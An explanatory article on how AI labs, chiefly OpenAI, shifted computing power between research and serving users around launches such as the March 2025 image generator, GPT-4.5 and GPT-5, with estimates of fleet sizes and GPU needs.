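# How AI labs have shifted computing power between research and users around product launches

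## What labs divide between research and users, and who decides

Developers of large AI models depend on a limited supply of specialised chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates, and Google also designs its own equivalent, the TPU. The industry calls the processing capacity of these chips compute and measures it in chips, chip-hours or the electrical power the chips draw. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, need compute both to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers. The same chips can often do either job. When a new product attracts far more use than planned, someone has to decide whether to take chips from researchers or limit users' access. Several companies publicly faced this decision in 2025 and 2026.

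### Training, experiments and serving

A large training run produces the model. Engineers link tens of thousands of chips into one cluster, and the chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

Research experiments are the work around that run: trying out ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. They use far more compute than the final runs. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and about a tenth of that went to the final runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu also found that final runs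 took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their figures when they listed on the stock exchange. The final runs' share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after a failed one.

Training runs and experiments make up research compute. The rest goes to serving, also called inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. Serving includes questions typed into ChatGPT and requests sent through the API, the interface through which developers pay to use a model in their own software. It brings in the revenue, and it is the only one of these uses whose size the lab does not set itself. A lab can delay an experiment by a day, which slows research somewhat, but users notice immediately if they get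 no answer.

### Why launches cause shortages

The load on a lab's serving chips depends on how many people use a model, how often they use it and how much calculation each request needs. A launch can raise all three within hours. A surge in use after OpenAI's first developer conference, in November 2023, led it to stop taking new subscribers for its $20-a-month plan. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that it did the same with its $200 plan in September 2026, about a week after launching GPT-6 Astra. Astra can operate a desktop computer for the user, and OpenAI had warned that it could use up a customer's allowance faster than the previous model, so the load could have grown even without new customers.

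The supply of computing power takes time to expand. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance, and that usage sometimes runs ahead of capacity and sometimes behind it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start working roughly six weeks to six months after Nvidia books their sale.

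Labs can sign contracts for computing capacity much faster than data centres can be built, so announcements about capacity are easy to misread. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States years early, with 3 of the 10 contracted in the previous 90 days. Yet at the end of 2025 the company was using about 1.9 gigawatts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's October 2026 share filing, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion. Very little of the capacity a lab has contracted can help it in the week of a launch. The relevant lag is the time between a surge in demand, or a decision, and the change in capacity that users or researchers experience.

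### Reallocate, ration or add capacity

A lab that runs short of serving capacity can respond in three ways, and it can combine them.

- **Reallocation** means moving chips the lab already controls from one use to another, as OpenAI did for its image generator in March 2025, when it took some from research.
- **Rationing** means limiting what users can get. The lab may delay access for some customers, close sign-ups, or tighten its rate limits, which cap how much one user or customer may use in a given period.
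- **Adding capacity** means building or renting more. The quick version is to rent a data centre that somebody else has already finished, and SpaceX now rents out part of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Moving chips from research to serving users looks like the fastest way to get a lot of serving capacity, since the chips are already installed and powered. The speed depends on the technical work involved and on which chips the lab has. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its most advanced models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure, so training and serving run at least partly on different machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models in their own clouds for their own customers. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over those chips and so be unable to move them to research.

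Outsiders mostly see the rationing, and they can't tell from a new rate limit whether the lab has protected its research computing or cut it. Suppose an invented lab has 100 units of compute, with 50 for research and 50 for serving users, and demand from users rises to 80. The lab could leave research alone and cap usage at 50. It could move 15 units from research to serving and cap usage at 65, which would take 30% of research's compute. Or it could move 30 units and impose no limit, in which case research would lose 60% of its compute and users would notice nothing. A lab could also impose a limit when demand is flat, because it has moved chips out of serving to start a training run.

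A lab's public explanation may leave out what happened to research computing, as OpenAI's did for the September 2026 pause. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said that the $200 plan put the most strain on the company's systems, that existing accounts would continue as before and that more capacity was coming. His statements, as Osmonbekov reported them, covered rationing and added capacity but not research chips. An outsider would need a statement about the research side, or figures for the split before and after, to learn whether research gained or lost.

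### How big the pools are

OpenAI has published more about its total computing capacity than its rivals have. Friar gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), 1.9 gigawatts would power around 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch treats the figures as year-end levels and converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. OpenAI's capacity grew 9.5-fold in gigawatts over two years but about 17-fold in H100 equivalents, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

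| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power in use at year end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | about 1.9 GW |
| H100 equivalents (median estimate) | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.74 million |
| Cloud compute spending over the year | no figure | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Share for research and training | no figure | about three quarters | about half |

The conversion is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the end of 2025. This is partly because OpenAI has not made clear whether its gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. A separate estimate based on the company's cloud bills is close, at 1.64 million.

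Epoch AI is even less sure about Google DeepMind, for which its estimates range from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, and about Meta's AI lab. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.58 million for DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The Anthropic estimate is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, wrote for its own investors.

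Research's share of the total is harder to establish. The 2024 split in the table comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September of that year. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, doubled the research figure to $2 billion, and arrived at $5 billion for research and training against $1.8 billion for serving. The guess has little effect on the split, since research and training would still have taken 69% of the total without the doubling, compared with 74% with it. A larger weakness is that the documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections.

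The serving figure also presumably excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks this could have required up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. The omission matters little here, because OpenAI could not have given those chips to its researchers.

By 2025 the split had moved to roughly half and half, according to Epoch AI's update of September 2026. Research's share had fallen by about 25 percentage points, but spending on research and training still rose by some 60% in a year, to a little over $8 billion of the $16.3 billion total. Spending on serving more than quadrupled, so most of the new capacity went to users. Anthropic seems to have leaned further towards research, with most of its 2025 compute spending going to research and training.

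Annual totals like these are of little use for studying a launch. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its entire fleet from research to serving for two weeks, the split for the year would have shifted by about 0.4 percentage points, too little to show in figures this rough. But based on the fleet's size at the end of 2025, researchers would have lost about 174,000 H100 equivalents for those two weeks, more than the highest estimate for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5.

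With the same annual split, the amount of research compute a lab can spare for a launch can also vary greatly from week to week. The GPT-4.5 run probably lasted from May to September 2024, in a year when OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100 equivalents. On those estimates, the run occupied at least a tenth of the company's chips for months, and quite possibly several times that. Much of the research pool would have been committed to a single job if a launch had come in the middle of such a run, while many chips would have been waiting for new work a month after it ended.

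### Who decides at OpenAI

In a 2025 interview reported by Business Insider, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how the company allocated computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who then ran the product side, set the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share among projects. A small internal team then reassigned chips as projects ended.

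When Simo took over much of OpenAI's management, Altman stayed directly involved in compute and research, and Brockman, the research head Mark Chen and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki were all expected to report to Altman, according to a Verge newsletter, *The power shift inside OpenAI*. Dividing compute between research and products was thus a matter for Altman and Simo, who oversaw products. Altman was hardly neutral, since he oversaw research while also serving as chief executive.

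In a 2025 episode of the Core Memory podcast, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen explained how OpenAI divides its research compute. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They allocate compute according to the ranking, which Chen sees as a way to tell a research staff of about 500 what the priorities are. Some projects get no compute for now, and he said turning them down is among his hardest decisions. He also said that people try to get around the process through "backroom deals", and that exploratory research gets more compute than training the final models, which fits the estimate for 2024.

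A review every month or two is far too slow for a surge in demand that builds in hours. The team that reassigns chips can act sooner, but in the routine Brockman described, it reassigns chips freed by finished projects, so no experiment has to stop. If a launch needs more chips than are free that day, someone with authority over both research and products has to interrupt running work. Public accounts describe the routine in some detail but include little about how such exceptions are made.

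When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told the newsletter Key Context that the company had been short of compute for many years. He said that every team had people whose productivity depended directly on how much compute they got, and that allocation caused the most intense conversations inside the company (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

Before Google DeepMind or Meta's AI lab can divide computing power between research and users, its parent company decides how much goes to the lab and how much to cloud customers or other businesses such as advertising. Epoch AI could not establish how either parent makes this decision, which is the main reason its estimates for the two labs span such wide ranges.

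The chain of people who decide how OpenAI divides its compute has changed since Brockman described it. Simo went on health leave in 2026 and did not return, and several other senior executives left within a few months. Hayden Field reports in The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* that Brockman now runs the consumer and enterprise products as well as the core infrastructure, while Altman concentrates on research and the company's long-term direction. Field adds that allocating compute has caused trouble for every executive there, as researchers complain that they get too little and the product side wants all of it. Simo's part in allocating compute has presumably passed to Brockman.

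## OpenAI's image generator, March 2025: chips taken from research

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and within two days the company did not have enough GPUs to meet demand. Two of its leaders later said they had moved chips from research to serve those users, which makes this the clearest known case of reallocation at a large lab. Outsiders still know far more about the limits users ran into than about the chips that were moved.

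### From launch to free access

The generator was part of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's standard model at the time. In its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI promised access to both free users and subscribers from the first day. Drawing on interviews with two of OpenAI's engineering leaders, Orosz (2025) reported in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* that the company planned to give subscribers access first and free users access later the same day.

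OpenAI dropped that plan almost immediately. On 26 March Altman wrote on X that images were far more popular than the company had expected and that free users would have to wait "for a while", according to Engadget's *OpenAI delays rollout of ChatGPT's image generator to free users*. A few free users may already have had access, since TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* noted only that not all of them did.

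The phrase in TechRadar's headline comes from Altman's post of 27 March, in which he announced temporary rate limits while staff made the generator more efficient. He didn't give the new limit for subscribers but said that free users would soon get three images a day, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*. According to Orosz, OpenAI began gradually giving free users access on the same day Altman announced the limits, and traffic then rose sharply.

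Much of the new use came from India, where celebrities shared pictures of themselves in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, later recalled that about 5% of India's internet users had tried the generator over a weekend. On 30 March, Altman asked people to "please chill on generating images" and wrote that the team had not caught up with demand since the launch, according to Windows Central (2025).

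The largest reported spike came on Monday, 31 March. ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, compared with five days for its first million in 2022, as Altman noted in a post that TechSpot (2025) reproduced. By then OpenAI had been reporting trouble with new sign-ups for more than a day, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today* (2025).

Altman also warned on Monday that users should expect delayed releases, broken features and slow service while OpenAI dealt with "capacity challenges". eDiscovery Today's *Capacity Issues Will Cause OpenAI Product Delays, Says Altman* reports that the company had temporarily switched off video generation for new users of Sora, its video tool. In the same series of posts, Altman asked anyone who could quickly supply GPU capacity "in 100k chunks" to call. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s would have equalled about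 a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024. Probably no one had that many installed and unused.

Sources disagree about when free users got the generator. Engadget's *OpenAI's built-in image generator for ChatGPT is now available to free users* says "over the weekend", meaning 29 or 30 March. Altman's announcement that all free users had it is dated 1 April in the copy NDTV (2025) published from India, while BGR's *ChatGPT's Viral Image Generator Is Now Available To Free Users* says he made it "last evening". OpenAI most likely gave free users access in batches from 27 March and finished on the evening of 31 March in the United States, when it was already 1 April in India. If so, free users waited up to six days after OpenAI promised them the feature.

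### What the engineers did

OpenAI had planned for growth like that of DALL-E 3, the image generator it added to ChatGPT in October 2023. Sulman Choudhry, who ran ChatGPT's engineering, told Orosz that the load was "orders of magnitude larger" than anything the company had seen. OpenAI had launched several other products in March 2025 without such a surge, so it had little reason to hold a large block of GPUs ready for this one. It was already short of GPUs and had staggered the release of GPT-4.5 a month earlier for lack of capacity.

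The generator's design made the shortage worse. Each image held its GPU and memory until it was finished, and the system could not restart an interrupted image. OpenAI therefore needed enough GPUs for the busiest moment of the day and could not use the spare ones at quieter times to clear a backlog. On the first or second night, the team decided to rewrite the system, which took a few days and nights. The new version could queue requests from free users until GPUs were available. Free users waited longer for their images, but OpenAI could serve more of them with the same chips.

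The engineers also applied rate limits and, in Orosz's words, made the service more stable by "increasing compute allocations". The engineering account contains no more direct reference to the transfer from research, and it omits the number of GPUs added and their source. Some of these GPUs could have come from other products, because ChatGPT and the developers' API still shared a couple of clusters when the surge began. The team hurried to separate the two during the launch to keep the API stable for paying developers.

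File storage hit its limits, the databases overloaded, and the login and sign-up systems nearly failed, so more GPUs would not have solved everything. These problems may have contributed more to the sign-up trouble of 30 and 31 March than a lack of chips did. Orosz reports that ChatGPT had been "GPU constrained" a year earlier and was by then "everything constrained", whereas Altman's posts about melting GPUs emphasized the chips.

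OpenAI's engineers say they avoided major outages. BGR's *Why Did ChatGPT Go Down This Week?* contradicts this, and the eDiscovery Today writer could not get a single image for several days. The accounts probably differ partly because they define an outage differently. The team deliberately kept the site open by letting it slow down, and a user whose image never arrives may well call that an outage. The worst was over quickly. Morris (2025), in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*, found the site working normally on 1 April, and Orosz writes that the usual rate limits returned shortly after the peak.

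This recovery doesn't show when OpenAI reallocated the chips. Within about a week OpenAI had limited users, rewritten the generator, tuned its databases and given the service more compute, and any of these could have reduced the waiting times. The extra compute arrived before Orosz published on 13 May, most likely during the first week, when the team was struggling to keep the service up. But nobody at OpenAI has said publicly when it decided to take chips from research or when those chips began making images.

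### What Altman and Brockman admitted

In a clip posted on 20 May 2025, Sam Altman said that the surge in use of the new image generator had forced OpenAI to "do a lot of unnatural things", including borrowing computing capacity from research and slowing down some features (Okemwa, 2025, Windows Central). He said that making an image took a lot of compute and that he had never seen a company face such an influx of use.

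Brockman gave the second account in a video that OpenAI posted in December 2025. Business Insider reported on it on 18 December, according to Ground News' *OpenAI has a circular 'compute flywheel' chart* (2025). Brockman said OpenAI did not have enough compute to keep the image launch going, so it made "some very painful decisions" and moved "a bunch of compute" from research to serving users. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* has the fullest quotation.

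The two accounts agree on the direction of the move and its cause but differ slightly on whether it was temporary. Altman spoke of borrowing chips, which implies that research got them back, while Brockman spoke of taking them. Neither said how many chips moved, which research projects lost them or when they returned. They also didn't say whether staff stopped experiments partway through to free the chips or waited for them to finish, which would reveal a lot about how fast a lab can reallocate computing power.

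OpenAI does not appear to have filled these gaps since. Turley and Mark Chen, the research chief, discussed the image launch in July 2025 in OpenAI's podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*. Both had been surprised by its success, and they talked about the model's quality and how people used it, but not about the chips. Chen helps decide which research projects get compute, so he presumably knows what they lost. In March 2026, Turley called GPUs "zero sum" on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* and said that a company without more of them has to make very hard trades. He was speaking generally and gave no figures for the image launch.

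Demand did not fall back after the first rush, which could have made it harder to return the chips. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March, up from 300 million at the end of 2024. In mid-April Altman suggested in an interview with TED that the user base had doubled in a few weeks, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune. On 23 April OpenAI began selling the image generator to developers through the API, as it had promised to do within weeks of the launch. It would hardly have added that load during an emergency, so the shortage had probably eased within a month. Researchers may have waited much longer for their chips, though, since OpenAI could have kept using them to meet the continuing demand until new capacity arrived.

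### How many GPUs the images needed

OpenAI has published the number of images its users created, which allows a rough estimate of the chips it took to make them. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced that 130 million people had created over 700 million images "since last Tuesday", the day of the launch, according to Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*. That was about nine days, so OpenAI was making an average of about 900 images a second. OpenAI later gave the same figure of 700 million for "just the first week" in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). Over exactly seven days the average would be nearly 1,160 a second, but "the first week" looks like a rounding of the nine days in Lightcap's announcement.

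The number of GPUs in use is the number of images generated per second multiplied by the GPU-seconds each image takes, where a GPU-second is one GPU working for one second. OpenAI has not published how many GPU-seconds an image takes, so the table below uses an assumed range of 10 to 60. The last column also uses a guess that the rate in the busiest hours was three times the nine-day average.

| Assumed GPU-seconds per image | GPUs at 900 images a second | GPUs at 1,160 images a second | GPUs at a peak of 2,700 images a second |
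|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 11,600 | 27,000 |
| 30 | 27,000 | 34,800 | 81,000 |
| 60 | 54,000 | 69,600 | 162,000 |

All these figures are for GPUs that are busy all the time. If the chips had been busy only half the time, OpenAI would have needed twice as many.

OpenAI's own publications help somewhat to narrow the range of GPU-seconds per image. OpenAI warned in its launch post that images would often take "up to one minute", but that is the time a user waits, which can differ a great deal from the GPU time. Several GPUs may work together on one image, which would raise the GPU-seconds above the wait. A GPU may also handle many users' images at once and so spend only part of its time on each.

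The prices that OpenAI set for developers on 23 April give a looser but more useful limit. It charged roughly $0.02 for a low-quality image, $0.07 for a medium one and $0.19 for a high-quality one. If an hour of GPU time cost OpenAI $2.50 (an assumed figure) and it did not sell images at a loss, a medium image took at most about 100 GPU-seconds and a low-quality one at most about 29. Any profit margin would lower these limits. But images may have taken more GPU time in March, since the engineers had a month to make the generator more efficient before OpenAI set these prices. It is also unclear which of the three quality levels matched what ChatGPT users were getting.

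The way the model draws suggests a lower number. It builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*, whereas DALL-E 3 used the more common method called diffusion. OpenAI counts these pieces as tokens, the same unit it uses for text, and charged developers $40 per million. A medium image at $0.07 therefore contains at most 1,750 tokens. If a GPU produced 100 tokens a second across all the users it was serving, the image would take 17.5 GPU-seconds. At 500 tokens a second, it would take 3.5. Both speeds are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the extra passes that Orosz says the system makes to sharpen the picture. Still, the lower half of the 10-to-60 range seems more plausible than the upper half, and the true figure could be below 10.

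If the GPUs in the table were H100s, making the images would have occupied, on average, between 2% and 14% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. The fleet had grown by March, so the real shares were somewhat smaller. At the low end, OpenAI could perhaps have found the chips without much difficulty. At the high end, it would have needed about as many chips as Epoch AI estimates were in the training cluster for GPT-4.5, and "very painful" would be a fair description. If research had been using half of the fleet and supplied all the GPUs for the images, it would have lost between 5% and 28% of its compute.

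The number of GPUs taken from research almost certainly differed from the table's estimate. It could have been much smaller, because ChatGPT's existing serving chips must have taken some of the load. It could also have been larger, because many of the new users stayed to use the rest of ChatGPT, and their conversations needed GPUs too. The estimate counts only the images that OpenAI managed to make after rate limits and queues had held demand down. It does establish a scale of thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs. It would be hard for images alone to explain hundreds of thousands, except perhaps for a few hours at the peak.

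### Whether the executives had reason to exaggerate

Both admissions came from people who were arguing for more data centres. Gizmodo treated Brockman's video partly as a justification for investments far beyond what OpenAI's revenue could pay for, and partly as an excuse for having fallen behind. Google had recently released Gemini 3 to great acclaim, and Altman had declared a "code red" in response, so it was convenient for OpenAI to say that its research had suffered because its products were too popular. OpenAI followed the video with a chart showing that more compute leads to better products, and then more revenue. Brockman was still arguing for more compute in 2026, when he suggested that the lab with the most compute would win if the leading labs' models kept improving at a similar pace, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*.

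This objection is weaker because Altman gave his account about six months before Gemini 3 came out, so he can't have invented it to explain why OpenAI had fallen behind Google. His account also fits what he posted during the surge, when he warned that releases would be delayed.

It does not remove the suspicion about data centres, however. Altman was speaking to Bloomberg's Emily Chang for a programme about Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. *Inside Stargate with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* shows Chang visiting its site in Abilene, Texas. In DataFunTalk's paraphrased transcript, *Sam Altman Reveals the ‘Stargate’ AI Infrastructure Blueprint and Its $500B Future*, Chang asks him what happens inside the company during such a surge and how Stargate would help. He replies that OpenAI had no idle GPUs to draw on, and that more compute would mean more AI for users. The image launch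 was an ideal example for making that case. The two leaders' accounts match, but they are not independent, because both work for OpenAI and have the same interest in the answer.

Still, it seems unlikely that they made the transfer up. OpenAI was so short of compute that it held back a feature it had promised and switched off part of another product. Taking compute from research is also awkward for a lab to admit while it competes for researchers. And the engineers, in explaining how they kept the service running, confirmed that ChatGPT received more compute during the surge, though they didn't say where it came from.

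The interest in data centres is a better reason to doubt how much the transfer set back research. A speaker who wants more chips has an incentive to exaggerate the sacrifice and to leave out problems with databases and sign-up systems, which more chips would not have fixed. Brockman's "a bunch" could mean a few thousand GPUs for a week or 50,000 for two months, and neither he nor Altman named an experiment that stopped or a model that was delayed because of the transfer.

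## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, 2025: staged access and a published order of priority

A month before the image generator launched, OpenAI ran short of GPUs and made some customers wait for a new model. On 27 February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, to developers and to subscribers on ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan. Quartz reported that Altman wrote on X that the company had wanted to include the $20 Plus plan on the same day but had grown a lot and was "out of GPUs". Plus subscribers would get the model the following week, once OpenAI had added tens of thousands of GPUs. Large business and university customers would get it a week after that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025).

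The shortage began before the launch. TechSpot (2025) reported that ChatGPT users had noticed slow answers from the standard model, GPT-4o, for some weeks. It also reported that OpenAI already had the tens of thousands of GPUs and only needed to install them. Hundreds of thousands more were on order.

On 4 March Altman warned that the Plus release would probably take a few days. In a post that appears in TechRadar's *Sam Altman tweets delay to ChatGPT-4.5 launch* (2025), he wrote that giving everyone access at once would have meant a very low rate limit. On 5 March OpenAI said the rollout would take one to three days, then declared it complete about an hour later, according to Kocpc (2025). Plus subscribers had waited six days, and their use of the model was still tightly limited. One subscriber worked out from on-screen warnings that the cap was about 45 to 50 messages a week, according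 to *Plus User ChatGPT 4.5 Usage Limits* (2025) on OpenAI's forum.

The six-day lag was short because it covered only the end of an installation that OpenAI had planned before the launch. It would have been far longer if the company had still had to order the chips.

### Why a larger model needs more chips

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to GPT-4.5 and $150 per million it produced. Those prices were 30 times GPT-4o's $2.50 for input and 15 times its $10 for output, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025). Prices include a margin and may reflect what customers will pay, but a gap this wide suggests that GPT-4.5 needed many times more GPU time for the same amount of text.

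Much of the reason is memory, because a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that outside experts put GPT-4 at up to 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4.5 at up to 4 or 5 trillion. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, one copy of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would therefore need 23 H100s, and one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would need 63. The lab would need all 63 even if only one person were using the larger model.

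Each conversation in progress takes up more memory. The GPUs also have to read a large part of the parameters from memory for every token they produce, so a bigger model generally produces fewer tokens per second on the same chips. An OpenAI engineer said in 2023 that GPU memory was often a tighter limit than computing speed, according to The Stack. The lab has to run more copies of a model when many people use it, and each copy of GPT-4.5 may have needed almost three times as many chips as a copy of GPT-4. Opening GPT-4.5 to the much cheaper Plus plan was therefore a large commitment of chips.

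### GPT-4.5 leaves the API

OpenAI had warned on launch day that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API for long. On 14 April, less than seven weeks later, it told developers it would remove the model from the API on 14 July and recommended the cheaper GPT-4.1 instead. A spokesperson said the company was doing this "to prioritize building future models", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*. OpenAI gave developers much the same reason in a 2025 thread on its developer forum, where a user summed up a livestream by Kevin Weil, then chief product officer, as saying that OpenAI needed the GPUs back. That summary is at least as much a joke as a report, so it adds little to the official statements.

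Those statements suggest that OpenAI moved computing power from serving users to research, the reverse of what it did for the image generator, but they don't prove it. "Building future models" takes engineers' time as well as GPUs, and OpenAI could have used the freed chips to serve GPT-4.1. If chips did go to research, they went slowly, since developers had three months to move their software to another model.

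ChatGPT's paying users kept GPT-4.5 until August, when OpenAI removed it along with most of its other older models. The company soon restored several of them after complaints, but brought GPT-4.5 back only for Pro subscribers. Altman explained that "it costs a lot of GPUs" (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

### The surge after GPT-5

OpenAI replaced those models with GPT-5, which it released to free and paying users on 7 August 2025. Five days earlier, Altman had asked users to bear with "capacity crunches", as Dataconomy (2025) reported. On 8 August he predicted "a severe capacity challenge" for the following week, according to NE Herald's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025).

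Accounts of the surge in API use differ slightly. On 8 August Altman wrote that API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Axios' *Sam Altman* reports that he told reporters at a dinner on 14 August that it had doubled in 48 hours, and that a lack of compute was now holding the API back. Both can be true if traffic jumped on the first day and stayed there. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, about the same dinner, reports that API revenue doubled, rather than traffic. The restaurant was loud and Platformer's reporter relied partly on handwritten notes, so traffic is the safer version. OpenAI published no absolute figure for API traffic or revenue.

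ChatGPT was also using more compute per person. GPT-5 can reason, which means it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and a GPU has to produce every token in those steps. The share of people using a reasoning model on a given day rose from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers and from under 1% to 7% among free users, according to figures from Altman in *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (Çelebi, 2025).

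If someone who uses reasoning needed ten times as much compute as someone who doesn't, the average load per Plus subscriber would have risen by 94%, and the load per free user by about half. The factor of ten is a guess, and GPT-5 may have needed less compute than the models it replaced. Still, ChatGPT could have contributed as much to the shortage as the API did.

OpenAI nevertheless raised usage limits for its subscribers. At launch, Plus users could send 200 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking when they selected it manually, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). By 13 August the limit was 3,000, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025). Few people send 3,000 messages a week, so the load must have grown by much less than the limit. Still, by raising the limit fifteenfold in a week,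 OpenAI clearly chose to give those customers scarce capacity.

### The order of 12 August

On 10 August Altman promised to explain how OpenAI would make "capacity tradeoffs" over the coming months. He gave three examples: ChatGPT against the API, existing users against new ones, and research against product. He published the order of priority on 12 August:

1. Customers who already pay for ChatGPT get more total usage than they had before GPT-5.
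2. API customers get what they need, up to the capacity OpenAI has already allocated to the API and the commitments it has made. This leaves room for the API to grow by about another 30%.
3. OpenAI improves the quality of the free version of ChatGPT.
4. OpenAI serves new demand for the API.

He added that the company would roughly double its compute fleet over the next five months, so the situation should improve. VentureBeat asked OpenAI what baselines it was using for the 30% and the doubling, but had not received an answer by the time it published.

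The order puts existing customers ahead of new ones, as OpenAI's pause on new $200 subscriptions did a year later. It also puts free users ahead of new API customers, who would have paid, and Altman did not explain why.

### How fast demand and the fleet grew

A fleet that doubles in five months grows by about 15% a month. At that rate, it would have grown by a little under 1% in the two days in which API traffic doubled, and it would need almost two months to grow by 30%. If API traffic had kept doubling every two days, it would have used up its 30% of spare capacity in about 18 hours.

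This comparison overstates the gap because the API uses only part of the fleet. OpenAI has not published the API's share, so the shares in the table are assumptions.

| API's share of the fleet before the surge | Growth in the whole fleet needed to double the API's capacity | Time needed at 15% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11 days |
| 10% | 10% | 21 days |
| 20% | 20% | 40 days |

The times are calculated as if every new chip went to the API, but Altman's order of priority put paying ChatGPT users first, so the real times would have been longer. Within weeks or months, new chips could have caught up with a single doubling of demand, provided demand then levelled off. Until then, OpenAI had to rely on spare chips, more efficient software, reallocation or rationing.

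Altman's 30% figure suggests that OpenAI did more than ration. API traffic had doubled from its level before the launch, and on 12 August there was room for 30% more. If traffic is a fair measure of compute, the API's allocation was by then 2.6 times what its customers had been using a week earlier. Five days of growth at 15% a month would have added about 2% to the fleet, far too little to explain this for any of the shares in the table. Either OpenAI had held a large reserve for the launch, or GPT-5 needed less compute per request than the models it replaced, or the API received chips from elsewhere in the company. Those chips could have come from research, but Altman's figures give no reason to prefer that explanation to the others.

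Two days later he said that compute was limiting the API, which is hard to reconcile with 30% spare capacity. Customers may have used up that capacity by then, or he may have meant new API demand, which was last in the order of priority.

The promised doubling over five months was close to OpenAI's normal pace. On Epoch AI's median estimates, its computing fleet grew by an average of 13% a month during 2025. Since OpenAI commits to capacity years ahead, most of the chips it expected by January 2026 were presumably on their way before GPT-5 came out. Even so, the five months planned for the doubling covered most of GPT-5's time in ChatGPT, because OpenAI retired the model from the product on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

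### Whether OpenAI was protecting research

Altman had said he would explain several tradeoffs, including the one between research and product, but his four priorities all concern customers and leave out research. They determine how serving capacity is divided, but not how much of it there is.

Suppose again that a lab has 100 units of compute, half of them for research, and doubles its fleet to 200. It could leave research at 50 units and triple serving to 150, which would cut research's share from half to a quarter without taking any chips from it. It could also keep the split even and give research 100 units, or take 10 units from research during the launch and return them later. Altman's order of priority is compatible with all of these. OpenAI's 2025 spending is consistent with most new capacity going to users, but an annual total can't show how the company divided its compute in August.

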